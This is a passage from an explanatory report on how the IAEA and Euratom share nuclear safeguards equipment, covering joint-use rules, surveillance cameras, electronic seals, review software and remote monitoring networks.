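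The adversary may also tamper with the scene the instrument measures, for example by placing shielding near a radiation detector. Assessing only the electronics would miss this.

The IAEA plans for a hostile state even at a fuel plant in a friendly one, because a safeguards agreement exists to test the state's own claims about its nuclear material. The state is therefore the obvious party to guard against, and the plant's operator might have its help. The assumption is harder to justify on cost, because a partner with no intention of cheating pays for the same protection as one that might.

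### Approval and the vulnerability assessment

The IAEA's Deputy Director General for Safeguards, who heads its inspection department, must approve every Joint Use Arrangement. Inspectors and plant managers therefore cannot start sharing an instrument by informal agreement.

The IAEA must also carry out a vulnerability assessment of the system as the parties will use it together, in addition to the one it makes when it first authorises an instrument. Suppose the IAEA has approved a radiation detector in a sealed cabinet that only its staff can open. If the operator then wants a live copy of the signal in its control room, engineers have to add a connector, a cable and perhaps a computer, none of which the original assessment covered. Finch and colleagues describe the assessment as independent. The 2022 definition allows a review by the IAEA, external experts or both.

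Tolk and Zendel want the IAEA involved while the partner is still designing the plant and the instrument, because adding authentication to a finished design has proved expensive and may be impossible. Early involvement also makes inspections quicker, because designers can reduce the area of enclosure that inspectors have to examine for tampering. Where possible, the equipment should also monitor itself for tampering.

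If a shared instrument does not meet every requirement, the parties can agree case by case on other measures to make up for the shortcoming. The IAEA may also use data from an operator's ordinary, untrusted equipment as additional information, to check whether they are consistent with the evidence it has verified.

Inspectors did something similar at a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, West Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the inspectors recorded events by hand from the operator's paper charts for 25 selected tanks, and several times used these records to resolve discrepancies or confirm the operator's declarations. Nobody had authenticated the charts, but they were reasonable evidence because the operator would have needed great effort to falsify several of them consistently. A modern plant keeps such records in a database, where one person with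 the right access might change them all.

### Seals, access and patches

The partners keep joint-use equipment under either IAEA seals or common seals, which both of them use. The IAEA's partner cannot open the equipment unless someone from the IAEA is present. If a power supply fails, a plant engineer who could replace it in minutes may have to wait for an inspector or technician to arrive.

Failures of this kind are normal in a large system. In the 2014 guide, the IAEA reports that the components of its unattended systems typically have a mean time between failures of more than 150 months. A plant with 20 such components, each failing on average once in 150 months, should expect a failure about every seven and a half months. If a failure interrupts the record, inspectors may have to measure the nuclear material again to re-establish how much is there.

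The IAEA reduces this risk by installing duplicate sensors and backup batteries, and many operators with a lot of IAEA equipment store spare parts on site under an IAEA seal. If a system transmits data remotely, staff in Vienna can resolve most technical problems without a visit. These measures make the access rule easier to accept, but sharing an instrument that the plant also needs for production may still be inconvenient.

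The IAEA must approve and install every upgrade and software patch itself. The software determines which readings the instrument signs, so anyone who could replace it might make the instrument sign false readings with its genuine key. The IAEA's 2022 glossary uses the term *security critical component* for hardware or software that holds sensitive information on which the equipment's security depends. If such a component is compromised, the IAEA can no longer authenticate the equipment's data or use them as independent measurements.

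The patch rule can delay security fixes. Ordinary computer security depends on installing fixes quickly, and the assumed adversary may know of weaknesses that are not yet public. A partner waiting for the IAEA's approval may run software with a known flaw for longer than it would like. The rule is still sound, because someone could use an unapproved patch to alter the instrument, but it works well only if the IAEA reviews patches promptly.

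The arrangement should also settle who calibrates and maintains the equipment. The parties can limit the IAEA's control to part of the equipment. According to the 2014 guide, the IAEA may seal only that part and check the system's performance against reference standards, while the parties co-ordinate the maintenance schedule and its costs.

### What the partner may see, and when

The IAEA's general policy is to avoid sharing data, although Tolk and Zendel acknowledge that almost every joint-use arrangement involves some sharing. The partner may have to wait for data and may never receive some of them. If data leave an enclosure unencrypted, the IAEA should treat them as already shared.

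Some signals reveal more than the data they carry. The partner can infer from a missing reading that the equipment has failed, which is especially serious for a seal. Similarly, when a motion sensor switches on a camera, anyone who could see the switching signal could learn how much movement the sensor ignores. Tolk and Zendel therefore want the system to disguise such signals.

The most important rule is that operators must make their declaration before they see the inspectorate's data. Every measurement has some error, and an operator that knows the error on a particular batch can adjust its declaration to exploit it.

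The numbers in this example are invented. An operator knows that a batch contains exactly 10.00 kg of plutonium. The shared instrument has a random error (one standard deviation) of 0.5%, or 0.05 kg, and inspectors query any difference larger than three standard deviations, or 0.15 kg. This time the instrument reads 0.07 kg too low.

| What the operator does | Declaration | Reading | Difference inspectors see | Material missing |
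|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly declares the batch before the reading | 10.00 kg | 9.93 kg | 0.07 kg | None |
| Removes 0.07 kg before the measurement and declares the full batch, without seeing the reading | 10.00 kg | 9.86 kg | 0.14 kg | 0.07 kg |
| Sees the reading, declares that amount and then removes the rest | 9.93 kg | 9.93 kg | None | 0.07 kg |

The operator that sees the reading first can steal material and still declare a figure closer to the reading than the honest operator's. The operator that removes material without seeing the reading risks a query. Here it avoids one by 0.01 kg, but if the instrument had read 0.10 kg too low, the difference would have been 0.17 kg and the inspectors would have asked why.

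An operator could gain little from the random error in a single batch, and these errors partly cancel out over time. Over 400 batches, they would typically sum to about 0.05 × √400 = 1 kg, in either direction. An operator that had seen every reading could exploit the total only if it happened to come out low.

A steady error is more dangerous than a random one. Suppose poor calibration makes the instrument read 0.5% low every time, so that a 10.00 kg batch reads about 9.95 kg. An operator that sees the readings can declare 9.95 kg for each batch and then remove 0.05 kg. After 160 batches it would have 8 kg, the amount of plutonium that the IAEA counts as one significant quantity, and its declarations would have matched the readings throughout. If the operator has to declare before seeing the readings, its honest declarations of 10.00 kg will average about 0.05 kg above them. After 25 batches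 the random errors should average out to about 0.01 kg, so this gap would stand out and the IAEA would know to check the calibration.

Other records may still expose the theft. If an earlier instrument had measured the same plutonium as 10.00 kg, the accounts for that part of the plant would show a shortfall. The timing rule therefore matters most where the shared instrument makes the first accurate measurement. At the start of a reprocessing plant, for example, earlier figures for the plutonium in spent fuel are usually calculated estimates. The rule is also useful with honest operators, because an operator that copies the instrument's reading provides no check on the instrument or on the operator's own records.

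Computers can now apply the rule quickly. The IAEA's 2022 glossary describes a *near real time system*, which compares the events an operator declares with those that safeguards equipment records. If the two match, the system can notify the operator that an irreversible step, such as welding a spent-fuel canister shut, may go ahead. The operator need not see the underlying reading. But each refusal would give the operator information about the reading, and an operator that could keep revising its declaration until the system accepted it could work the reading out. The system would need to keep the original declaration and require an explanation for each revision.

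### Why a trusted partner is still a potential adversary

Partners often find these limits frustrating and, according to Tolk and Zendel, ask, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel reply that, in many cases, the trust a partner wants would let it alter the equipment or the data, which would call the independence of the IAEA's conclusion into question. Only a directive from the IAEA's Director General could allow such trust, and without one the partner "must be viewed as a potential adversary".

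People also ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's data or equipment. Tolk and Zendel say that, without adequate protection, the only valid answer is "I don't know". A long record without incidents is reassuring only if the IAEA would have noticed any tampering. Similarly, a partner's good reputation, even if deserved, doesn't prove that a particular reading is genuine.

The IAEA also has to convince governments that do not share its confidence in the partner. Signed data and seals that the IAEA's own staff have checked give those governments evidence to judge. In 1992, Hans Blix refused to delegate the IAEA's tasks to Euratom for much the same reason.

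The strict treatment can benefit the partner, because if material goes missing, a partner that could not have altered the instrument can much more easily show that it did not. Leaving any exception to the Director General also spares technicians from deciding which governments deserve trust, a political judgement that would be likely to cause offence.

The rule's weakness is that it ignores how likely a partner is to cheat. A multinational inspectorate has less reason to help a plant conceal a diversion than the plant's own government might have, and staff from many countries would have to keep the secret. The IAEA could therefore reasonably accept weaker protection for some minor data. Letting the partner change the instrument would be much riskier, because the IAEA would then have to rely on the partner's word to support its finding.

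### Rokkasho, where the partners are a state and an operator

The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan, built to separate plutonium from spent fuel, shows why the IAEA wants to settle these matters early. Ehinger and Johnson called it the largest challenge the IAEA had faced up to 2009. In slides from a disarmament forum in Tokyo, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2011) put the inspection effort at Rokkasho at 1,200 person-days a year, about as much as the IAEA spent in all the states under its Euratom agreement after the 1992 reform. Instruments that reduce the time inspectors spend at the plant can therefore save a great deal of work.

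In the early years of safeguards, operators did not have to send the IAEA their design information until six months before a plant opened. By then the building was finished, and any inspection equipment had to fit around it. Ehinger and Johnson conclude from experience up to and including Rokkasho that the IAEA must take part early and consider authentication in the design of both the plant and its equipment. Operators must supply the verification requirements in time for the builders to include them. Ehinger and Johnson also warn that the state and operator have to commit to a long negotiation, which turnover among the IAEA's staff makes harder.

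Japan's national authorities have also developed instruments for sharing. In an abstract for the IAEA's *Equipment Security and Considerations for Joint Use* (2014), a symposium session, Taketeru Nagatani of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency described safeguards work for J-MOX, a mixed-oxide fuel plant then under construction. Japan's nuclear regulator and the IAEA divided the development work, and the regulator took on systems for measuring the fuel. The adversary assumption fits this case closely, because the authority that supplies the instruments belongs to the state whose declarations the IAEA verifies. Euratom belongs to a group of states and has enforcement powers over operators, so its interests are less closely tied to any one plant or government.

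### How far the conditions applied to Euratom

On paper, the conditions apply to Euratom. Finch and colleagues list it among the parties that need a Joint Use Arrangement, with the same requirements for approval and independent vulnerability assessment as other partners. Tolk and Zendel don't name Euratom but refer to "national or regional" systems, and the IAEA's definition of joint-use equipment also covers regional authorities.

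Public sources do not show how strictly the IAEA applied the conditions to Euratom, including whether it assessed each shared system separately, whether it ever relaxed the rule on access, or whether a Director General issued a directive granting Euratom greater trust. Tolk and Zendel's work deals mainly with operators and state authorities, perhaps because it was a contribution to a Japan-IAEA workshop, which is how Finch and colleagues cite it.

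Two sources from 2014 provide some indirect evidence. The IAEA's guide advises operators to label equipment cabinets because Euratom and the IAEA sometimes use similar cabinets or the same ones. At the IAEA symposium session, Johan Stronkhorst of the European Commission reported that the two inspectorates' joint monitoring networks generally ran in complete isolation from operators' computer systems. This isolation suggests that both inspectorates took the operator seriously as a threat, but it reveals little about how they guarded against each other.

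Slides that JAEA published in 2011 propose expanded co-operation with Euratom at facilities in the European Community, including joint-use equipment and authentication of measurement equipment. As part of this co-operation, the IAEA would verify or evaluate Euratom's measurement systems as well as the operators'. The slides are a conference proposal, and they do not establish that the IAEA had adopted this as policy or was already doing it.

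The rule that no partner may open shared equipment alone can also conflict with one-job-one-person. In the reactor scheme that Thorstensen and Chitumbo described in 1995, a Euratom inspector could visit without an IAEA colleague and replace the sealed surveillance unit. This is compatible with the rule if the inspector exchanges the unit without opening it, since the IAEA can later examine the seals and the recording. If the inspector has to open the unit to repair it, the 2009 rule would require someone from the IAEA to be there, which would eliminate the saving in travel. It is unclear whether the IAEA read its rule this way or made a specific exception for Euratom.

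The rule on declarations works differently between two inspectorates, because the operator declares what is in the plant. Euratom could see a reading at once without being able to adjust the declaration. But if it passed the reading to the operator too soon, the IAEA's precautions would be useless. The inspectorates therefore have to agree on limits to what each may tell the operator, as well as what they may show each other.

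## Surveillance cameras and seals used by both inspectorates

Inspectors use cameras and seals to monitor nuclear material between inspections. Once they have counted the fuel in a storage pond, a camera above the pond can show that nobody has removed any since, so they don't have to count it again at every visit. They call this *continuity of knowledge*. A recording is also easier to share than a visit, because the IAEA and Euratom can examine the same pictures separately.

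### From film to the DCM-14

In early 1976 the IAEA had about 60 optical surveillance systems, mostly adapted film cameras. Some inspectors had to develop the film in their hotel bathtubs, as Richter recounts in *Containment and Surveillance*. Video began to replace film in 1991 and produced far more pictures to review. A German company then developed a review station called MORE, which picked out pictures where the scene had changed. Both the IAEA and Euratom adopted it while each was still developing its own cameras.

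The DCM-14, a digital camera module that came into use in the late 1990s, converted the signal from an ordinary video camera into digital pictures inside a housing that inspectors could seal. It compressed, signed and stored the pictures, and could encrypt them. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), the agency built five basic systems around the module, from a portable unit that ran on batteries for up to 100 days to a network of up to 16 cameras. A 2-gigabyte card in the smaller systems held up to 150,000 pictures of about 13 kilobytes each, enough for about 520 days at one picture every five minutes.

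By January 2002 the two inspectorates had common criteria for testing new equipment, and an Australian team had evaluated the DCM-14 under a joint Australian-German project. The IAEA's 2011 equipment list includes two surveillance systems that Euratom developed, DigiQuad and FAST, and describes FAST as being for joint use.

### The Next Generation Surveillance System

The Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS) replaces the DCM-14. According to *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* (Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi, 2016), its technology dates from around 2007 and it was first used in the field in 2010. The IAEA planned to use it routinely from 2012. Hadfi's *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014) attributes the system to more than five years of work by the IAEA, other inspectorates, national support programmes and commercial vendors.

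The system's camera, the DCM-C5, has a five-megapixel colour sensor and can take up to one picture a second. It can record four different views at the same time, so one camera can sometimes replace several older ones. The most detailed account of its security is in *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

### The path of one picture

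Inspectors choose beforehand how often an NGSS camera, such as one above a spent-fuel pond, takes a picture. The interval can be anywhere from one second to ten minutes or more, according to *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016), an article in the IAEA's magazine. The IAEA wants at least two pictures of any item that moves through the scene, so that inspectors can tell which way it went. If a crane needs at least 12 minutes to carry a container across the camera's view, one picture every six minutes is enough. Still pictures use less battery power than continuous film and are easier to analyse.

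The camera signs the 14:00 picture with a private key stored in its own memory. It then encrypts the signed picture with AES, a standard cipher, using a 128-bit key, and writes the result to an internal memory card.

Each camera has an interface unit, housed in a cabinet that shows evidence of tampering. The unit pulls the encrypted picture from the camera and saves a second copy on its own card. A storage unit in the cabinet then copies the picture to two mirrored solid-state drives, making four copies in all. Batteries in the camera and the cabinet keep the system running if the plant's power fails.

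An inspector can collect the data on site, or the system can send them to headquarters if the state permits it. Review software then decrypts the images, checks their signatures and shows them to the inspector, who compares them with what the operator declared. For example, if the operator declared no fuel movements for a period when an image shows a container hanging from the crane, the inspector would ask the operator to explain.

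The camera signs each picture before encrypting it, so an inspectorate that has decrypted a picture can give it to another body with the signature still attached. The second body can check the signature against the camera's public key without trusting the first. The signature also reveals any change to the stored data, which AES alone would not do in the mode that Sandia lists.

The camera signs and encrypts each picture before sending it, so the plant's ordinary cables and computers don't have to be trustworthy. Richter made the general point that if a sensor in a digital safeguards system stores its own data securely, the inspectorate can buy the other components off the shelf and let commercial contractors maintain them. A contractor could still delete pictures, but the gap would be obvious because the camera should produce one every six minutes, and its internal card may still hold the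 missing ones.

### Three cryptographic layers and a secure core

Fournier writes that three layers of cryptography protect NGSS data but doesn't name them. They are probably the signature, the encryption of the stored picture, and Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects ordinary web pages. TLS encrypts and authenticates traffic between the camera and the other equipment, including commands. Protecting commands matters because an intruder who could tell the camera to take only one picture an hour could act unseen between pictures without altering any of them.

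TLS protects data only while they are travelling, whereas the other two layers also protect stored pictures.

The camera's sealed core contains the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the cryptographic keys. Because the sensor is in the core, pictures are signed before they leave it. If someone breaks into the housing, the camera destroys its keys and can no longer sign pictures that inspectors would accept. Earlier pictures should remain readable if, as the design implies, the decryption keys are outside the camera.

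A false alarm would also destroy the keys and interrupt the record. A secure core does not stop an intruder from putting something in front of the lens. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder for the DCM-14 to detect this, since an object close to the lens would change the measured distance.

In December 2021 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, showed journalists one of the agency's cameras after Iranian claims that outsiders could hack the cameras and use them to spy. According to the Jerusalem Post, he said a cyberattack was impossible because the camera was not connected to a network, and that physical tampering would leave a trace. His argument about cyberattacks applies only to cameras that work offline. NGSS cameras can also work on a network, where security depends on the cryptography and on good control of the keys.

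### Keys, housing and settings

A public key is useful only if inspectors know which camera it belongs to. A *certificate* is a signed statement that links a key to its owner, and the body that signs it is the *certificate authority*. In the NGSS, an inspectorate is the certificate authority and signs the certificate for the camera's public key, while the camera keeps the matching private key. A master key inside the camera encrypts all its private keys.

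| Item | Who controls it, according to Sandia and the IAEA | What their descriptions leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Key that signs pictures | The camera holds it | Who sets or resets the camera's master key |
| Certificate for that key | An inspectorate issues it | Whether the IAEA, Euratom or both do so at shared sites in the EU |
| Access to pictures | A "user" with a certificate receives all the camera's data | Which bodies hold the keys that decrypt each view |
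| Settings | A "root" user with a certificate and a password | Which body has this access, and whether the other must agree to changes |
| Secure core | Opening it destroys the keys | Who may install a replacement at a shared site |
| Parts outside the core | Third parties may replace them | Whether Euratom or the operator may do so with no IAEA staff present |

The system also has a "device" level of access, which provides only encrypted data. It suits storage equipment, which has to copy pictures but not read them. Changing the configuration through the web interface requires a password and a physical token containing valid certificates.

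Hadfi writes that the IAEA's existing key infrastructure supports data sharing, key management and joint use. This suggests that the IAEA issues the certificates for shared cameras, though it doesn't rule out a parallel Euratom system. If the IAEA is the only issuer, Euratom depends on it to certify the right camera, since an issuer could in principle certify a counterfeit camera's key. Euratom could protect itself with little effort by recording the public key when its own inspectors see the camera installed and comparing it with the one in each later recording.

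Control of the settings is more sensitive. An inspectorate with sole root access could lengthen the interval between pictures and leave its partner with a genuine but useless record. Neither body has much reason to do this deliberately, but it could happen by mistake. Requiring both to approve changes would prevent it but would slow repairs. Alternatively, one body could make changes alone, with the camera sending both a signed notice of each change.

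The secure core also makes the IAEA's rule that no partner may open shared equipment alone easier to follow. In 2011 the agency described a design in which other people could replace parts outside the core without compromising the authenticity of the data. If the IAEA applies its rule only to the core, a Euratom technician at a shared site could replace a failed power unit alone.

### How several reviewers can use the same pictures

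In 2014 Hadfi reported that the IAEA had set up joint-use procedures for the NGSS, which let several inspectorates and states share and review data securely and independently. He did not describe the procedures in his abstract, but Sandia's account of the certificates shows what the camera could support.

The DCM-C5 can store up to seven certificates. One is for signing pictures, one is for an optional communications key, and one identifies the authority that the camera trusts for its connections. The remaining four are for encrypting pictures, which gives one for each of the camera's four views. Pictures from one view are therefore probably readable with a single private key, and there are several ways to give two inspectorates access:

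- Both inspectorates could hold a copy of the decryption key. This is simple, and neither could use the key to forge a picture, because the signing key is separate. But a leak from either would expose the pictures.
- Two of the camera's views could cover the same scene, with one encrypted for each inspectorate. They would share no secrets, but the camera would have to store twice as much and could cover fewer different scenes.
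- One inspectorate could decrypt the pictures and pass them on with their signatures. The other could confirm that each picture was genuine but would have to look for gaps in case some were missing.

Any of these would let the IAEA and Euratom reach independent conclusions. Sharing the key seems most practical between two bodies entitled to much the same information. Separate encryption is better for a partner that should see only one part of a plant.

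The IAEA generally avoids sharing data with states, and in 2009 it introduced an automated system for the cases it approves. The operator or state authority submits an encrypted declaration, and the system releases the relevant data for that facility only after checks that include whether the keys are valid and the data are of adequate quality. This enforces the rule that the partner must submit its declaration before seeing the inspectorate's data. The checks the IAEA described do not establish whether the declaration is true, so inspectors still have to compare it with the pictures.

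The IAEA also claimed in 2011 that partners could easily use the NGSS together "without additional security or authentication measures". That was optimistic for a system not yet in routine use. The camera may need no extra hardware, but a new partner adds people, keys and connections that the IAEA has to cover in its vulnerability assessment.

### Electronic seals

The IAEA's most common seal is a numbered metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. It is cheap and quick to attach, but it can be used only once. An inspector must remove it and take it to Vienna, where staff compare scratches and solder marks inside the cap with earlier images. Because the cap can't be examined in Vienna and Luxembourg at the same time, the IAEA and Euratom could share it only if they also shared the reference images or relied on one body's examination.

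An electronic seal can give both inspectorates the same record on site. After 1990, the IAEA and Euratom both began using VACOSS, an electronic seal from the German research centre at Jülich. The IAEA started withdrawing it in 2006 and has replaced it with the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS).

The EOSS closes a loop of optical fibre around whatever inspectors want to secure. About eight times a second, it sends a pulse of light through the fibre to check that the loop is intact. The seal records the time, date and duration of every opening. The fibre's core is only 9 micrometres wide, and in 2011 the IAEA knew of no way to splice it between pulses. Switches and a fine wire mesh protect the electronics against opening and drilling. If the seal detects an intrusion, it erases its keys. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years ensures that it has the power to do this.

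Inspectors can connect as many as 32 of these seals in a chain. In the NGSS, they can also connect the seals to a camera's interface unit, so that a seal triggers the camera. If a plant has to move a sealed spent-fuel cask when no inspector is present, the crew opens the fibre loop, the seal logs the time, and the camera takes a picture. The crew closes the loop again after the move. Inspectors later check that the log, the pictures and the operator's declaration all show the same sequence. If someone cut the cable between the seal and the camera, the trigger would fail, but the seal would still keep its own log and the camera would take its regular pictures.

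This arrangement lets operators handle seals, under conditions that have become somewhat looser. In 2011 the IAEA allowed staff of the operator or the state to attach an EOSS if inspectors checked it before anyone detached it. By 2016, according to Fournier, national authorities and operators could attach or detach electronic seals, and the seal recorded each change. Operators don't have to wait for an inspector, and the inspectorates save a visit. But the only evidence of what happened while the seal was open then comes from the seal and the camera, so the camera must have a clear view.

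A *common seal* is a single seal that two inspectorates both accept as their own, so using the same model of seal is not enough. The IAEA's conditions allow partners to protect shared equipment with common seals, but its 2011 list of ten sealing systems describes none of them as common to the IAEA and Euratom. If the two shared an EOSS, it would need a signature like the NGSS camera's, because a shared secret key would let either of them forge the seal's log.

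The European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the IAEA have also developed a substitute for some seals, a laser curtain that detects anything crossing it. With the curtain, inspectors may not have to climb up to individual casks to seal them. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a plan for development work that needs outside support, describes the curtain as suited to joint use. At the time, the IAEA had provisionally authorised the curtain and installed it at Argentina's Atucha-1 reactor, and it was testing others in Belgium and Germany.

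### GARS and NGSR

A camera that takes a picture every six minutes produces 21,600 pictures in 90 days. An inspector who looked at each for one second would need six hours per camera, and most of the pictures would show nothing happening. Richter reported that recording only changes in the scene could cut the number by a factor of up to 20, to as few as 1,080 in this example.

The General Advanced Review Station Software (GARS) does much of this filtering during review. It decrypts pictures, checks their authenticity, detects changes between them and displays pictures from several cameras together. Developers designed it for the DCM-14 and later modified it for the NGSS. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) notes that safeguards inspectorates had used GARS for more than two decades, and that it had become hard to maintain and no longer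 suited the way inspectors worked.

Its successor, NGSR, plays synchronised recordings from both the DCM-14 and the DCM-C5. Reviewers can arrange the cameras to follow an object through a plant, save their progress and produce fuller reports. The IAEA led the development, and its staff wrote the 2021 paper with colleagues from the European Commission. Both inspectorates tested the program extensively. Thomas and colleagues don't mention in their abstract who paid for the program. According to the IAEA's 2022–2023 plan, the United States and European Commission support programmes were helping to develop image-analysis methods for later versions.

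Thomas and colleagues reported that IAEA inspectors who tried NGSR expected it to reduce review time significantly. They gave no figures in the abstract, and the organisations that collected these opinions had also built and tested the software. A stronger test would have inspectors review the same recordings with both programs and measure how long they took and how many staged fuel movements they missed. Counting missed movements matters because a program that hid relevant pictures would also save time.

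The IAEA finished the core software in May 2021 and authorised it for reviews at headquarters. Portable computers used at plants needed more testing and extra security features, and the agency planned to seek authorisation for them after field tests in the third quarter of 2022. It also hoped to add artificial intelligence that could identify and track relevant objects, and to release this for testing by the end of 2022, but that date depended on recruiting a junior engineer. The work required labelling large numbers of old surveillance pictures by hand, which could be done only in Vienna because the pictures are confidential.

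### Numbers, delays and a successor

The IAEA had 1,133 video cameras in the field in 2009, more than 1,200 in 2014 and more than 1,400 in 2016. Grossi put the number between 1,000 and 2,000 in 2021. These worldwide figures include cameras at sites where Euratom plays no part. In 2016 the IAEA also had more than 23,000 seals installed, and it issued and checked about 16,000 metal caps a year.

A fleet of 1,400 cameras needs constant repair. If whole cameras ran as long between failures as the IAEA's typical components, more than 150 months, there would be up to about 112 failures a year. The actual rate could be higher, because a camera has several components and may face intense radiation. In its 2022–2023 plan, the IAEA named radiation damage and the scarcity of reliable batteries among its main challenges.

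The plans for replacing the cameras have slipped or changed several times.

| Date | Plan for surveillance cameras |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Replace the DCM-14 with the NGSS from 2012, finishing by 2020 |
| 2014 | Replace more than 1,200 cameras with the NGSS within four to five years |
| 2016 | Start replacing the NGSS itself from 2025 |
| 2022 | Replace the NGSS after 2028 |
| January 2026 | Seek outside support for the capabilities of future cameras |

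The 2014 plan meant installing between 240 and 300 cameras a year, often in plants with outdated infrastructure. During the pandemic, lockdowns limited access to the IAEA's laboratories, quarantine kept technicians from travelling, and a backlog of non-critical maintenance built up. Batteries and solid-state storage also became harder to get, so the agency tried to keep more in stock.

Finker and colleagues expected the NGSS to become obsolete from 2025 and wanted a successor that would last at least ten years after installation. In 2022 the IAEA was still defining what users needed and planned a workshop on this for the end of that year. The successor's working name may be XCAM, which the IAEA's plan lists as the abbreviation for "new generation surveillance camera".

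The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, published in January 2026, lists next-generation capabilities for cameras among 17 top priorities that need outside support. Its examples are surveillance that does not rely on visible pictures and cameras that can withstand different climates, but it names no model, supplier or delivery date. The NGSS therefore seems likely to remain in use for some years. By 2029 its basic technology will be more than 20 years old, which is a long time for electronics and for cryptography that has to resist attack by a state.

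### The case for one design, and its risks

Few organizations other than safeguards inspectorates buy safeguards cameras. The IAEA repeatedly looked for commercial products and found that even the closest matches would need expensive modification. Richter writes that member states therefore help develop custom equipment, so the price the IAEA pays doesn't include the development cost.

Joint procurement spreads the development cost over more cameras. For a hypothetical camera that cost €10 million to develop, this would come to €20,000 per unit if the inspectorates bought 500, but only about €6,700 if they bought 1,500. With one design, the inspectorates also need only one set of spare parts, one training course and one vulnerability assessment of the basic camera. Hadfi adds that the IAEA used independent assessments of suppliers' reliability and controls to keep prices competitive when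 it bought the NGSS.

Shared equipment exposes both inspectorates to the same problems. The manufacturer of VACOSS stopped supporting it, so every user needed a replacement. GARS became difficult to maintain for every inspectorate that used it. If the successor to the NGSS is late, Euratom will have the same ageing cameras as the IAEA and no separate design to fall back on.

Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers a possible diversion route with two devices that don't share a way of failing, such as a camera and a seal. If an adversary had a 1% chance of defeating each device unnoticed, and the two chances were independent, the chance of defeating both would be 0.01%. Two cameras of the same design could share a hidden security flaw, and the chance of defeating both would then stay close to 1%, even if they belonged to different inspectorates.

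Separate cameras for each inspectorate would avoid some of this risk but bring back the duplication that the 1992 reform was meant to remove. It makes more sense to share the camera and pair it with a seal or radiation detector of a different design. Because the NGSS uses published cryptographic standards, Euratom's specialists could also write their own small program to check signatures and verify the IAEA's results. This would cost far less than a second camera and would expose an error in the shared review software that both inspectorates might otherwise miss.

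## The shared monitoring network linking sites to Luxembourg and Vienna

At European plants that both the IAEA and Euratom verify, cameras, electronic seals and measuring devices feed one shared on-site network. Stronkhorst, Levert and colleagues (2014), in *The Security Plan for the joint EURATOM/IAEA Remote Monitoring Network*, reported that the two bodies had installed surveillance systems in all the larger civil nuclear facilities in Europe. The networks generally had no connection to the operators' computers. A growing number of sites also used remote data transmission to send instrument data each day, without an inspector's visit, to servers in Vienna and in Luxembourg, where Euratom reviews its recordings.

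### From the sensor to two headquarters

Suppose a crane lifts a cask of spent fuel out of a reactor's storage pond on a Tuesday. The camera above the pond photographs the cask, and a radiation detector near the exit registers a rise in count rate. When the crew opens the sealed door, the electronic seal logs the time. Equipment in an on-site cabinet stores all three devices' records until the daily transfer. By Wednesday, inspectors in Luxembourg and Vienna can compare the records with each other and with the operator's declaration that one cask left the pond.

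| Point on the path | Signing and encryption | Copies | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSS camera | Signs each picture, then encrypts it | One on the camera's own card | The inspectorates |
| Electronic seal | Holds keys, which it erases if it detects an intrusion | Its own log of openings | The inspectorates, though operators may attach or detach it on agreed terms |
| Measuring device | Public-key protection if it meets the IAEA's 2013 requirements; possibly weaker in older devices | Depends on the device | The inspectorates, or the operator if the device is the operator's own |
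| Collecting equipment on site | Can store signed and encrypted data without reading them | At least one more | The two inspectorates share it |
| Link out of the plant | May cross public networks, so the data need both protections | None | Partly outsiders, if the network is public |
| Servers | Review software checks signatures and decrypts | One set in each city | Presumably each inspectorate runs its own |

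In their abstract, Stronkhorst and colleagues call the site networks joint but do not say how the IAEA and Euratom divide the administration. The division matters most for the equipment that collects the data, where an administrator could delete data or stop a transfer.

If the site sends each headquarters its own copy of the data, Vienna receives it whatever happens in Luxembourg, but if one headquarters forwards the data to the other, the second depends on the first to send everything. Numbering the signed records would reduce that dependence. If records 4,101 and 4,103 arrived in Vienna without 4,102, the IAEA could ask for the missing record, which the site might still have.

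A slow connection can be enough for a daily transfer. Sixteen of the older DCM-14 cameras, each taking a 13-kilobyte picture every six minutes, produce about 50 megabytes a day. A line carrying 64 kilobits a second, the capacity of one digital telephone channel, could send a day's pictures in about an hour and three quarters. The NGSS's five-megapixel pictures need more capacity.

According to Stronkhorst and colleagues, the inspectorates installed remote transmission largely to make the data more secure and reliable. Any outside connection is also a possible way in for attackers, but a fire or a stolen cabinet cannot destroy a copy that has left the plant. Inspectors also find faults sooner. If a detector fails at a random moment between quarterly visits, they will learn of it about 45 days later on average. With daily transfers, the average wait is half a day, plus the time staff take to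 notice that data are missing.

Because the inspectors' network is isolated from the operator's computers, an intruder in the plant's office network has no direct route to the inspectors' data. The isolation also protects the plant from faults in the inspectors' equipment. The inspectorates therefore need their own cables and cabinets, in buildings that may have little room for them. The networks are isolated only "in general", so there may be exceptions, for instance where inspectors take readings from an operator's instrument.

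### RADAR, CRISP and a joint successor

Euratom collects much of its measurement data with RADAR (Remote Acquisition of Data and Review). According to Finch and colleagues, RADAR gathers data automatically from networked instruments, and staff can operate it remotely. Its companion analysis tool was CRISP (Central RADAR Inspection Support Package).

CRISP compares measurements from several sensors with the movements that the operator declared. For example, if an operator declared that a container of plutonium left a store at 14:00 and reached a workshop at 14:10, the software would check that the count rate rose at each detector along the route, in the right order and at about the right times. It could also calculate the mass of plutonium from the measurements. If everything matched, an inspector could move on to the next event. Otherwise, the inspector would examine the raw data.

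In 2013 the IAEA joined Euratom in developing the program, which they renamed iRAP. Smejkal, Nordquist and colleagues (2014) explain the arrangement in *Joint Partnership*. Under a licence agreement, the two bodies share the intellectual property and the development costs, so the IAEA could adapt existing code to its inspectors' needs instead of paying for a new program. Members of both organisations sit on a Change Control Board, which decides the scope of each project, tries to settle conflicts between groups of users early, and reviews new releases.

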